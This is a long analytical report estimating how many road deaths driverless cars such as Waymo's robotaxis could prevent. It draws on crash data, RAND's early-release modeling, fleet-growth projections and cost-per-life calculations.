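Until there is more data on deaths, the best guide to lives saved is the type of crash that driverless cars avoid. They are worst at avoiding being hit from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes from mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 12 more, another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction.

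Rear-end collisions make up 88 of Waymo's 182 injury crashes but only about 7% of fatal crashes nationally. Waymo had 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes than expected and 89% fewer injury crashes of all other kinds. If the same reductions applied to fatal crashes, deaths would fall by 0.07 × 48% + 0.93 × 89% = 86%.

Several of the deadliest types of crash fell sharply. Injury crashes involving only one vehicle fell by 97%, and those between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%. Head-on crashes are an important exception. Waymo's cars had 9 that set off an airbag, compared with 13 expected, and the difference could be chance. Driverless cars can't always avoid a driver who crosses the center line, even though they won't drift across it themselves.

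Waymo's injury figures look somewhat better than they should because some of its cars crash with nobody inside. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved empty cars. Six of those 31 injured or may have injured someone, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with people inside. If the empty cars had had the same injury rate as the occupied ones, the reduction in injury and possible-injury crashes would have been 66% instead of 75%. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and its airbag crashes are down 82%.

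Empty driving also adds traffic. If a robotaxi travels 1.5 miles in total for every mile with a passenger, an 82% reduction per mile becomes a 73% reduction per passenger mile (1 − 0.18 × 1.5). A driverless car that takes its owner to work would add fewer empty miles, but it would more often have someone inside who could be hurt in a crash.

### The claim that human error causes 94% of crashes

NHTSA investigated crashes from 2005 to 2007 and assigned the last failure in the chain of events to a driver in 94% of them. Supporters of driverless cars have often argued from this figure that human error causes 94% of crashes, so driverless cars could prevent nearly all of them. But the agency warned that the last failure was not the same as the cause of the crash. If a driver brakes too late on a badly lit road, the crash counts as human error, even if better lighting would have prevented it.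 Replacing drivers with software can also introduce new errors.

In 2020, IIHS researchers sorted more than 5,000 of the same crashes by the type of mistake. Failures to see a hazard accounted for 24%, and drivers who were drunk, asleep or otherwise incapacitated accounted for 10%. A driverless car with perfect sensors would avoid that third of crashes by seeing every hazard and staying alert. Most of the rest involved mistakes such as speeding or misjudging what another driver would do. Driverless cars would avoid those crashes only if their designers made them more cautious than people.

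Waymo designed its cars to obey the speed limit and yield readily. In 50 million miles, they rear-ended another vehicle twice in two-vehicle crashes, compared with about 22 times expected for human drivers. The reductions of 68% in all reportable crashes and about 80% in injury crashes are more than twice what the 2020 analysis estimated better sensing and constant attention would achieve, but still well short of 94%.

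Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated their software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These are the company's own simulations from one suburb, but they are consistent with results on the road, where most of the crashes Waymo's cars still have begin with someone else's mistake.

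Driverless cars' caution also causes some crashes. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco, where it stopped in the right lane. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. This crash would not appear in Waymo's comparison with human drivers, because nothing touched the Waymo. Police data also omit vehicles that aren't hit, so the comparison is consistent, but human drivers don't have the service limits that can make a Waymo stop on a freeway.

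The cars can also be less cautious than they should be. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates major transportation accidents, found that the car was going 17 mph when the child ran out between two vehicles. Waymo says the car slowed to 6 mph before impact, braking faster than a person could have. A careful driver might already have been going slower, because parents were dropping off their children.

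### Roads, weather and maintenance

Waymo's results come from city streets in mild climates, and many US traffic deaths happen elsewhere. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. None of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits above 45 mph, where human drivers had at least 20% of theirs.

**Rural roads.** The fatality rate on rural arterials is well above the national average, so each driverless mile there could save more lives. But higher speeds give the car less time to react. Head-on crashes are also a particular danger on undivided roads, and Waymo has not been proven to reduce them. A car that needs remote help may struggle where cell coverage is poor.

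Waymo now drives on some freeways but leaves those miles out of its comparison because it has too few of them. Freeways already have low fatality rates, so even a very good driverless car would save fewer lives per mile there than on other roads.

None of the five areas gets much snow, which can hide lane markings and cover sensors. In July 2026, Waymo said it would soon begin driverless operation in Denver, which should provide some winter data. The data cover darkness better than snow. About 41% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, so easy daytime driving doesn't explain its record.

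**Maintenance.** Waymo's cars are fairly new, and the company inspects and repairs them, but a front wheel came off one in Austin in May 2025, slightly injuring the passenger. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* describes this as arguably the crash, out of 45 serious ones, for which Waymo was most clearly responsible. Nobody knows how safe a 15-year-old driverless car with a third owner would be. Designers could prevent a car from driving itself with a faulty sensor, but owners would then need to pay for the repair or drive the car themselves.

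A software fault, unlike one person's bad driving habit, can also affect every car at once, and crash rates from past years may not reflect that risk. Waymo had to recall its software in December 2025 after its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses illegally, according to Humanoid Liability. In April 2026 the robotaxis of Apollo Go, a Chinese company, suddenly stopped across the city of Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

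### Other companies

Waymo's safety record can't simply be applied to its competitors, because none of them has published enough data for a comparable crash rate. Understanding AI collected the injury crashes that US companies reported over the same seven months:

| Company | Injury crashes, August 2025 to mid-March 2026 | Driverless miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 78 (includes crashes with only an airbag deployment) | Probably more than 100 million in the period |
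| Zoox | 5 | No comparable figure |
| May Mobility | 2 | No comparable figure |
| Tesla | 0, after 2 in July 2025 | No comparable figure |
| Apollo Go (China) | No public data | More than 118 million in total by February 2026 |

The counts for Zoox, May Mobility and Tesla include cars with a human safety driver. One May Mobility car hit a fire hydrant because its safety driver fell asleep with his hand on the steering wheel, which kept the car from steering. Tesla's zero is hard to interpret because the company removes almost all the important details from its federal reports and its robotaxi service is much smaller than Waymo's.

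In October 2023 another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise ended its driverless operations that month. Teoh and colleagues judged Cruise's car to be the likely or possible main contributor in 22% of Cruise's reportable driverless crashes, compared with 16% of Waymo's, but they had no mileage data for Cruise, so they could not calculate its crash rate.

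### Compared with a new car

A person who gives up an old car for robotaxis could have bought a new car with driver assistance instead. Swiss Re, which insures insurers, worked with Waymo to study this comparison, using liability claims over 25 million driverless miles. According to Waymo's summary, its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the average human-driven car and 90% fewer than cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Property damage claims were 88% and 86% lower, respectively.

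If average cars have 100 injury claims over some distance, Waymo's cars would have 8. That is 90% fewer than newer cars would have, so newer cars would have about 80. Switching from average cars to newer ones would therefore prevent about 20 claims, and switching from those to driverless cars would prevent about 72 more. The newer cars themselves probably prevent fewer than 20, because part of that reduction comes from the people who buy them.

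Comparing liability claims favors Waymo somewhat, because they mostly leave out crashes that were the other driver's fault. Comparing driverless cars with new cars instead of average ones makes little difference when the driverless car is this much safer than both. It would matter more if driverless cars were only slightly safer than average drivers.

The number of lives saved also depends on which drivers are replaced. Crashes involving drunk drivers account for 30% of deaths but a small share of miles, so a sober driver's death rate is perhaps 70% of the average. A driverless car with a death rate 70% below average would therefore have a rate only 57% below a sober driver's (1 − 0.30 ÷ 0.70). The average driver is the right comparison for the national total if the people who switch are typical. Robotaxis will save more lives if they mainly carry people home from bars, and fewer if they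 mainly replace careful commuters.

### How many deaths driverless cars prevent

These estimates are for driverless cars on the full range of American roads, compared with today's average driving:

- **Low, 35%.** This is the reduction in all crashes that the IIHS study found in San Francisco, and close to the third that the 2020 analysis expected from better sensing and attention. It could happen if most driverless cars are worse than Waymo's, or if they do poorly on fast rural roads and in snow.
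- **Middle, 70%.** Waymo's cars have had 68% fewer reportable crashes and, on very thin evidence, about 60 to 67% fewer fatal ones. The national figure would also be 70% if driverless cars prevented 85% of deaths on streets like those Waymo uses and 55% elsewhere, with half of all deaths in each group.
- **High, 85%.** This assumes that the reductions in injury crashes, weighted toward the types that kill, hold everywhere. A much higher figure is implausible because even perfect light vehicles could have prevented at most 92% of the deaths in 2024.

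In the comparison with a new car, the assumed death rate for a new car with driver assistance is 20% below average, based on the injury claims. The last two rows of the table use the 2025 total of 36,640 deaths in 3,324 billion miles.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented, compared with average driving | 35% | 70% | 85% |
| Deaths prevented, compared with a new car | 19% | 63% | 81% |
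| Driverless miles for each death avoided | 259 million | 130 million | 107 million |
| Deaths avoided a year for each 1% of national miles | 128 | 256 | 311 |

In the middle case, about 2,600 driverless cars that each travel 50,000 miles a year would together avoid one death a year. If each car traveled 10,000 miles a year, it would take about 13,000 cars.

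## Lives saved by an earlier or faster changeover

If driverless cars eventually drive half of all US miles, starting the changeover one year earlier would save about 11,000 lives, a few hundred a year over several decades. Robotaxis could speed up the changeover because each one drives about seven times as far in a year as an ordinary car, but they now drive only about 0.01% of US miles.

### Earlier and faster

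Suppose that driverless cars end up with half of all miles and prevent 60% of the deaths on them. The yearly saving is then:

***L* = 36,640 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 10,992, or about 11,000 lives a year**

The 60% is lower than the middle estimate of 70% because driverless cars will probably drive some extra miles. If they drive a third more miles than the trips they replace, the 70% falls to 1 − 0.30 × 1.33 = 60%.

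**An earlier start.** On a graph, the yearly saving climbs from zero to *L* as the cars spread. Starting Δ years earlier slides the whole curve to the left by Δ years. The lives gained are the area between the two curves, which is Δ years wide at every height from zero to *L*:

**Lives saved by starting Δ years earlier = Δ × *L***

The shape of the curve makes no difference. One year is worth 11,000 lives and five years 55,000.

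**A faster changeover.** If the saving climbs in a straight line over *T* years, it averages half of *L* during that time. Compared with an instant switch, the country loses *L* × *T* ÷ 2 lives. Shortening the changeover from *T*₁ to *T*₂ years therefore gives:

**Lives saved by a faster changeover = *L* × (*T*₁ − *T*₂) ÷ 2**

Going from 30 years to 20 saves 11,000 × 10 ÷ 2 = 55,000 lives, the same as starting five years earlier.

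Starting the changeover five years early saves as many lives in total as making it faster, but at different times. In a 30-year changeover, the yearly saving grows by 367 lives each year, so starting five years early saves an extra 1,833 lives a year for most of the changeover. With the faster changeover, the number of extra lives saved per year rises slowly to 3,667 in year 20, then falls to zero by year 30.

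| Years after the start | Starting five years earlier | Taking 20 years instead of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 13,750 | 9,170 |
| 10–20 | 18,330 | 27,500 |
| 20–30 | 18,330 | 18,330 |
| 30–35 | 4,580 | 0 |
| **Total** | **55,000** | **55,000** |

A government that counted only the first ten years would see a quarter of the benefit of the earlier start and a sixth of the benefit of the faster changeover.

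Fleet turnover limits how short *T* can be. Even if every new car were driverless from a certain date, driverless cars would account for only 61% of light-vehicle miles after ten years and 89% after twenty, according to the turnover model. Reducing *T* much below 20 years would require owners to scrap cars early or share them.

### RAND's case for early release

Both formulas assume that the early cars are as safe as the later ones. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves examined whether it would be better to wait if the first driverless cars were only slightly safer than people in RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared a rule that allows driverless cars onto the market when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with rules that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer.

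The model is simple, and the user supplies all the assumptions. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, list these inputs:

- how fast travel would grow without driverless cars
- how the safety of ordinary cars changes
- when driverless cars arrive, how fast they spread and how far
- how much they change total travel
- how safe they are at first, and how that changes
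- whether cars already sold can be upgraded

From these, the model calculates deaths in each year with and without driverless cars. It doesn't predict any of the inputs.

Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios. Releasing self-driving cars early saved more lives than waiting in the near term in most of them, and in the long term in all of them. The gain was thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017). In some scenarios, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths in the long run. At best, waiting saved about as many lives as early release.

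RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) works through two of the scenarios:

| | Release when 10% safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| On sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| About 90% safer than human drivers | 2035 | From the start |
| 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The two acceleration formulas account for most of this gap. With about 37,000 deaths a year, *L* is 37,000 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 26,640. The first scenario starts 20 years earlier but takes 10 years longer, so it should save 26,640 × (20 − 10 ÷ 2) = about 400,000 more lives, compared with RAND's difference of 520,000. Most of the rest probably comes from growth in travel, which raises deaths in RAND's baseline.

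### Does wide use make the cars safer?

In RAND's scenarios, the cars improve faster once many people use them, because developers learn from the miles driven. If that is wrong, waiting leads to fewer extra deaths. Suppose developers in the worked example could have made their cars 90% safer by 2035 without selling any. The wait would then be 15 years instead of 20, but it would still lead to about 245,000 extra deaths (26,640 × 10, minus about 20,000 because the early cars are less safe at first).

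A five-year wait would cause no net loss of life if it produced cars so good that the changeover took ten years less, because *L* × (5 − 10 ÷ 2) = 0. Kalra and Groves thought it implausible that cars would improve that quickly without being widely used.

Waymo's record is evidence against them on this point. Its cars reached about 80% fewer injury crashes on city streets with a fleet of only a few thousand, none of them sold to customers. But Waymo used public roads to improve them, so the record doesn't show that developers could have done it all on test tracks. The choice between 10% and 75% is largely out of date for Waymo's city service, but it still matters for newer companies, and for Waymo on freeways and in snow.

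### Safer than which driver?

A self-driving car that is 10% safer than average may be more dangerous than the driver it replaces. According to *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the average includes impaired drivers and cars more than 20 years old. If a sober driver's death rate is 70% of the average, a self-driving car with a rate of 90% of the average is 29% more dangerous (0.90 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 1.29). Total deaths nationwide would still fall if typical drivers switched, but many careful people would be safer driving themselves.

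*Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) notes that total deaths could fall while one group's deaths rise, and that society might reject that trade if, for example, more cyclists died. In Waymo's case, cyclist injuries have fallen about as much as other injuries.

A 10% threshold would also be nearly impossible to check, since measuring a death rate that precisely takes roughly 40 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock had already concluded in *Driving to Safety* that test driving alone can't prove the cars are safe before release. Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state safety offices, criticized the RAND study partly because there is no agreed measure of their safety. He called the analysis "deeply speculative" in *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives* (Mozes, 2017).

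RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company. It states that neither he nor his employers influenced the work.

### The risk of a backlash

The model has no input for the public's reaction to a bad crash. Kalra herself warned that a backlash against even a fairly safe car could stop the industry and lead to more deaths than any other outcome. She thought the best safety threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

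Under the Δ × *L* formula, releasing cars two years earlier saves 22,000 lives, while a backlash that delayed the changeover by ten years would lead to 110,000 more deaths. Early release is therefore worthwhile only if it adds less than a 20% chance of such a backlash (22,000 ÷ 110,000).

That chance is worth taking seriously because few drivers trust self-driving cars. *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites a survey in which 13% of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving car and 60% said they were afraid of one. There have also been attacks on the cars.

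But the regulators' latest intervention covered only freeways, not city streets. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that at least eight Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, 2026, and that three more did so days after a software update meant to reduce the problem. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The company then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

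So regulators acted strongly on a fault that had hurt no one, but they restricted only one company on one kind of road, which is far less severe than a ten-year halt. A crash that killed several children might get a very different response.

### How far a robotaxi drives

Waymo's cars drove about 6 million driverless miles a week in late November 2026, up from 3.9 million in the second quarter, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. Spread over 4,488 vehicles, that is about 70,000 miles a year each (6 million × 52 ÷ 4,488), compared with about 10,200 for an ordinary light vehicle.

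The cars drive many of those miles without a passenger. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) reports that riders spent 3.8 million hours in its cars that year. At an assumed city average of 15 to 20 mph, that is 57 to 76 million miles. Oh's *Waymos now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* gives a total of 171 million miles driven by the end of 2025. The cars had driven 50 million by the end of 2024, so they drove about 121 million in 2025, roughly 40 to 50% of them without a passenger. That share should fall as the service grows, because the next rider will usually be closer. For a large service, a reasonable guess is that a third of the miles are empty, which means 1.5 miles driven for each passenger mile.

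Robotaxis also wear out sooner than ordinary cars, which last about 20 years and 200,000 miles. Assuming a robotaxi lasts 350,000 miles, it would wear out in five years. Faster replacement can improve safety because a company could put a better sensor on all its robotaxis within five years, while the same sensor would take more than 20 years to spread through private cars.

### Robotaxis needed for 10% of US miles

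Ten percent of US miles is 332 billion. The number of vehicles needed depends on whether the target is 10% of the miles driven or 10% of the driving that people do now, since the second requires empty miles as well:

| Type of vehicle | Miles a year each | Vehicles to drive 332 billion miles | Vehicles to replace 332 billion miles of current driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi, at Waymo's current rate | 70,000 | 4.7 million | 7.1 million |
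| Robotaxi, less busy | 50,000 | 6.6 million | 10.0 million |
| Privately owned driverless car | 10,200 | 33 million | 33 million, if none drive empty |

If each self-driving car drove 70,000 miles a year, replacing a tenth of current driving would take about 1,600 times as many cars as Waymo has. If each car lasted five years, carmakers would have to build 1.4 million a year to keep the fleet at that size, which is about 9% of current US vehicle sales.

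Production plans are much smaller. Hyundai intends to build "tens of thousands" of robotaxis for Waymo in Georgia (Popa, *Hyundai's answer to the EV slowdown*, 2026), with commercial deliveries due to start in the fourth quarter of 2026 (金融界, *现代汽车为Waymo造车*, 2026). If Hyundai built 50,000, they would drive 3.5 billion miles a year, or 0.1% of the national total. At the middle estimate of one death avoided for every 130 million miles, they would prevent about 27 deaths a year. Toyota will also build cars for Waymo, but Waymo plans to use them first in Japan, starting in 2027, and then in the United Kingdom and its other markets (Waymo, 2026).

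The growth rate therefore matters much more than current plans. Waymo's fleet grew by about 50% in a year, from just over 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to 4,488 in November 2026. At that pace, it would take 18 years to have enough vehicles to do a tenth of current driving. If the fleet doubled every year, it would take between 10 and 11 years.

Other measures have grown faster, though unevenly. Weekly paid rides rose tenfold between May 2024 and March 2026, reaching 500,000, but Waymo has announced no higher milestone since. It had aimed for 1 million by the end of 2026, which FutureSearch considers very unlikely. Weekly miles have risen by about half since the second quarter, partly because each car now drives about a third more. A company can make a gain like that only once or twice before its cars are in constant use.

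### City miles

Robotaxis work best where many people want rides within a small area, but fatality rates are higher on main rural roads. San Francisco, where Waymo has one of its largest services, had 27 crash deaths in 2025. If driverless cars drove every mile in the city and prevented 70% of deaths, they would save about 19 lives a year.

However, the cars probably cut deaths per mile driven by more than 70% on streets like these. If the cut is 85% and the cars drive half a mile empty for each passenger mile, they would prevent 78% of deaths (1 − 0.15 × 1.5). If city miles are a quarter less deadly than average, that would save as many lives per passenger mile as preventing about 58% of deaths at the national rate (0.78 × 0.75). The 60% used for *L* is therefore reasonable for robotaxis too.

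Losing access to freeways lowers this estimate only slightly in a direct way, because freeway miles are relatively safe. The indirect effect is larger, because a robotaxi that avoids freeways is too slow for many longer trips. Second Thoughts' *Human Drivers Will Kill 11 People While You Read This*, which argues for faster deployment, also notes that Waymo maps and tests each new city before opening there, and that depots to charge and clean millions of cars don't exist yet.

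### Forecasts of private ownership

People can't yet buy a car that drives itself everywhere. Tesla comes closest with the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. In October 2026, Tesla was putting all of them into its own robotaxi service, according to Potter's *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026*. Elon Musk said in December that Tesla would sell "a few" that month and more in 2027, and invited customers can order one for $29,990, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). The software that would let an owner recover a stuck car isn't finished.

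Earlier forecasts for driverless cars were too optimistic. Nissan, Ford and others predicted high or full automation by the early 2020s. In *Automated and Connected Driving* (2024), Jungblut, Grube and colleagues expect driverless passenger cars to become widely available between 2030 and 2040 at the earliest.

For the European Commission, Duboz, Raileanu and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe*, estimated when Level 4 cars would reach 1% of new registrations: 2030 in a fast scenario, 2035 in the baseline and 2040 in a slow one. They based this on published forecasts and interviews with seven experts. To project sales after that, they used the Bass model, a standard formula for how new products spread:

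**New buyers = (*p* + *q* × share who have already bought) × those who haven't bought**

Here *p* is how strongly the product itself attracts buyers, and *q* is how strongly earlier buyers influence others to buy. Duboz and colleagues set *p* at 0.002, so almost nobody buys at first. With *q* at 0.3, chosen for illustration, a tenth of the eventual buyers have bought after 9.5 years, half after 17 and nine-tenths after 24.

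The most optimistic of these forecasts is for one city, Nashville. Dubey, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework to Forecast the Adoption of Novel Products*, asked 1,495 people there to choose between an ordinary car and a self-driving one costing 20 to 50% more. They then simulated how opinions would spread among friends and neighbors. In the simulation, self-driving cars reached a market share of about 85% in thirty years if the price started at $40,000 and fell 5% a year and if 90% of buyers were satisfied. But the people surveyed didn't have to pay for the car they chose, and they had no such self-driving car to try.

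Even partial automation, which is already on sale, may take decades to spread. Naumann and colleagues expect 54% of the fleet to have it in 2050, with an uncertainty range of 28% to 70%.

### Three paths to 2050

The projections below start from 36,640 deaths a year and count only savings beyond those that the cars of 2025 already achieve.

- **Driver assistance only.** Today's systems spread until every light vehicle has them. The saving climbs in a straight line from zero in 2025 to 1,500 lives a year in 2045 and stays there.
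- **Privately owned driverless cars.** They make up 4% of new light vehicles in 2031, 8% in 2032 and so on, up to 80% in 2050. This is close to the fast European scenario at the start. The turnover model converts sales to miles, and light vehicles drive 89% of all miles.
- **Robotaxis first.** They replaced about 0.006% of national driving in late 2026, after allowing for empty miles. That share doubles every year until 2035, then grows by 3 percentage points a year. It stops at 30% in 2044, on the assumption that companies can't keep cars busy in thinly populated areas.

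In the two driverless paths, the remaining human drivers still get driver assistance:

**Deaths avoided = 36,640 × 0.60 × driverless share + driver-assistance saving × (1 − driverless share)**

For private cars in 2040, that is 21,984 × 0.132 + 1,125 × 0.868 = about 3,880.

| Year | Driver assistance only: deaths avoided | Private driverless: share of miles | Private driverless: deaths avoided | Robotaxis: share of miles replaced | Robotaxis: deaths avoided |
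|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 150 | 0% | 150 | 0.01% | 150 |
| 2028 | 230 | 0% | 230 | 0.03% | 230 |
| 2029 | 300 | 0% | 300 | 0.05% | 310 |
| 2030 | 380 | 0% | 380 | 0.1% | 400 |
| 2031 | 450 | 0.3% | 510 | 0.2% | 490 |
| 2032 | 530 | 0.8% | 700 | 0.4% | 610 |
| 2033 | 600 | 1.6% | 950 | 0.8% | 770 |
| 2034 | 680 | 2.7% | 1,250 | 1.6% | 1,020 |
| 2035 | 750 | 4.0% | 1,590 | 3.2% | 1,430 |
| 2036 | 830 | 5.4% | 1,970 | 6.2% | 2,140 |
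| 2037 | 900 | 7.1% | 2,400 | 9.2% | 2,840 |
| 2038 | 980 | 9.0% | 2,860 | 12.2% | 3,540 |
| 2039 | 1,050 | 11.0% | 3,350 | 15.2% | 4,230 |
| 2040 | 1,130 | 13.2% | 3,880 | 18.2% | 4,920 |
| 2041 | 1,200 | 15.5% | 4,430 | 21.2% | 5,610 |
| 2042 | 1,280 | 18.0% | 5,000 | 24.2% | 6,290 |
| 2043 | 1,350 | 20.6% | 5,600 | 27.2% | 6,960 |
| 2044 | 1,430 | 23.3% | 6,210 | 30% | 7,590 |
| 2045 | 1,500 | 26.1% | 6,840 | 30% | 7,650 |
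| 2046 | 1,500 | 29.0% | 7,430 | 30% | 7,650 |
| 2047 | 1,500 | 31.9% | 8,040 | 30% | 7,650 |
| 2048 | 1,500 | 35.0% | 8,660 | 30% | 7,650 |
| 2049 | 1,500 | 38.1% | 9,290 | 30% | 7,650 |
| 2050 | 1,500 | 41.2% | 9,940 | 30% | 7,650 |
| **Total** | **23,000** | | **92,000** | | **95,000** |

Before 2035, it makes little difference which kind of driverless car comes first. Robotaxis then save more lives each year until 2046, and private driverless cars save more after that because they aren't confined to cities. The two totals are nearly equal partly because the assumptions happen to make them so. The country could also adopt both kinds. If robotaxis replaced 30% of driving and private driverless cars took 41% of the rest, they would save about 13,500 lives in 2050.

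The starting dates and growth rates are the weakest part of these projections. If private driverless cars arrived five years later, as in the European baseline, the number of lives they save by 2050 would drop from 92,000 to about 56,000. If they arrived one year earlier, they would save about 9,000 more. If robotaxis grew by 50% a year instead of doubling, they would reach 3.2% of driving about six years later, and the total number of lives saved would fall by about 40,000.

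The robotaxi path also needs about 21 million robotaxis to cover 30% of driving. Replacing each one after five years means building 4.3 million a year, more than a quarter of current US sales. Carmakers could do that if people bought fewer cars of their own.

Naumann and colleagues are far more optimistic about driver assistance, partly because they assume the systems will keep improving. They project that it will prevent nearly 6,000 deaths in 2030 and a third of all deaths in 2050. They expect it to save more than 150,000 lives over 30 years even if adoption and use are low.

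### Extra travel

Driverless cars could add traffic beyond their empty miles. People who can work or sleep on the way may accept longer commutes, and those who can't drive now would be able to travel alone. The net saving on the trips that driverless cars replace is:

**Net effectiveness = 1 − (1 − effectiveness) × (1 + extra travel)**

A car that is 70% safer per mile cuts deaths by 70% if travel stays the same, by 60% if travel grows by a third, and by 40% if it doubles. Deaths would rise only if total miles more than tripled (1 ÷ 0.30 = 3.3). If the car is only 35% safer, the low estimate, 54% more travel would cancel the whole benefit (1 ÷ 0.65 = 1.54).

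| Total deaths avoided, 2027–2050 | Driver assistance only | Private driverless cars | Robotaxis first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main projection (net effectiveness 60%) | 23,000 | 92,000 | 95,000 |
| No extra travel (70%) | 23,000 | 104,000 | 108,000 |
| Travel doubles on replaced trips (40%) | 23,000 | 68,000 | 70,000 |
| Deaths fall 1% a year anyway | 20,000 | 76,000 | 79,000 |

### If deaths fall anyway

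The last row of the table allows for other improvements, such as stronger cars and safer roads. If they cut deaths by 1% a year, the baseline in 2050 is about 28,500 deaths a year instead of 36,640, which leaves fewer lives for driverless cars to save. A falling baseline reduces the benefit of driverless cars more than that of a measure that works immediately, because most of their benefit comes late.

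Mind Matters' *Would Selling Self-Driving Cars Sooner Save Lives?* cited the 2018 decline in road deaths as a reason not to rush self-driving cars. Deaths then jumped during the pandemic, so a few years of decline don't reliably predict the next 25. If the 2.5% drop in the first half of 2026 continued every year, the baseline would be about 19,500 deaths in 2050, and private driverless cars would save about 5,300 lives that year instead of 9,940.

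Growth in driving, by contrast, would raise the number of lives saved. Naumann and colleagues assume that Americans will drive 1% more each year, close to the federal forecast of 0.9%. If the fatality rate stayed at its 2025 level, that growth would raise the baseline to about 47,000 deaths in 2050, and the same private cars would save about 12,700 lives that year. Keeping the baseline constant means assuming that human driving gets safer just fast enough to offset the extra miles.

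## The cost per life saved of replacing cars

Replacing every American car with a driverless one today would cost about $70 million per death avoided. Adding driverless technology to the new cars that people buy anyway would probably cost between $5 million and $15 million per death avoided. The federal government values preventing one death at $14.2 million, so the first plan is far too expensive and the second may be worth paying for.

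### What new cars cost

Buyers paid a record average of $51,109 for a new vehicle in October 2026, according to KFBK News Radio's *New Vehicle Prices Hit Record High In October* (2026). Electric vehicles averaged $56,220. The average asking price is $52,635, according to Kirchner.

The average new-car price is high partly because Americans buy large vehicles. In October, compact cars averaged about $28,000, midsize SUVs $50,570 and full-size pickups $67,912 (Woodard, 2026, *Average New Car Price Hits New Record High*). In June, subcompact SUVs averaged $31,113, according to the car-pricing company Kelley Blue Book (2026). A compact car costs much less than the average and has most of the same safety equipment, but it protects its occupants less well in a collision with a heavier vehicle.

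### Replacing the whole fleet at once

Replacing all 289 million light vehicles at $51,000 each would cost about $14.7 trillion, which is an upper limit on the cost. Carmakers would need 18 years to build that many at the current rate of sales.

The benefit lasts only until people would have replaced their old cars anyway. Suppose the replacements are ordinary new cars. Protecting people in the oldest cars as well as new cars do would avoid about 1,500 deaths a year, and putting driver assistance on every car would avoid another 1,500. If that benefit shrinks to zero over 20 years of normal turnover, the total is 3,000 × 20 ÷ 2 = 30,000 deaths avoided:

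**$14.7 trillion ÷ 30,000 = $490 million per death avoided**

Even if new cars had a death rate 20% below today's average, as insurance claims suggest, the cost would be about $200 million.

Driverless cars would do better. If every new car were driverless from now on, other cars would drive 64% of light-vehicle miles after five years, 39% after ten and 22% after fifteen, according to the turnover model. These shares add up to 9.6 over all years, so replacing the whole fleet today would gain the equivalent of 9.6 years of full adoption. At the middle estimate of 70% fewer deaths, this would avoid 36,640 × 0.70 × 9.6 = 246,000 deaths. If each driverless car cost $10,000 more than an ordinary one, replacing the fleet would cost $17.6 trillion, or $72 million per death avoided.

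These figures overstate the true cost, because much of the $14.7 trillion is money people would have spent on new cars later anyway. After buying 289 million new cars, Americans would need very few more for years.

### Replacing one old car early

Replacing a car early has two costs. The owner loses whatever value the old car had left, and pays for the new one sooner:

**Cost = value of the old car + price of the new car × (1 − 1 ÷ (1 + *r*)^*n*)**

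Here *r* is the interest rate and *n* is the number of years by which the purchase moves forward.

New cars lose about 55% of their price in five years, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Car Values*. If a car then loses 10% of its remaining value each year, one that cost $30,000 new (an assumed round figure) is worth $30,000 × 0.45 × 0.90^10 ≈ $4,700 after 15 years.

In the turnover model, a 15-year-old car lasts another 11 years on average, which is probably a little too long, so suppose this one would have lasted ten. At 3% interest, the owner could set aside $37,900 today and have the $51,000 for a new car in ten years. Buying it now therefore costs an extra $13,100. Adding the value of the old car brings the total to $17,800, about a third of the sticker price.

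If the new car only protects its occupants better, the country must replace about 63,000 old cars to prevent one death a year. Over ten years, that is one death avoided for every 6,300 cars:

**6,300 × $17,800 = $112 million per death avoided**

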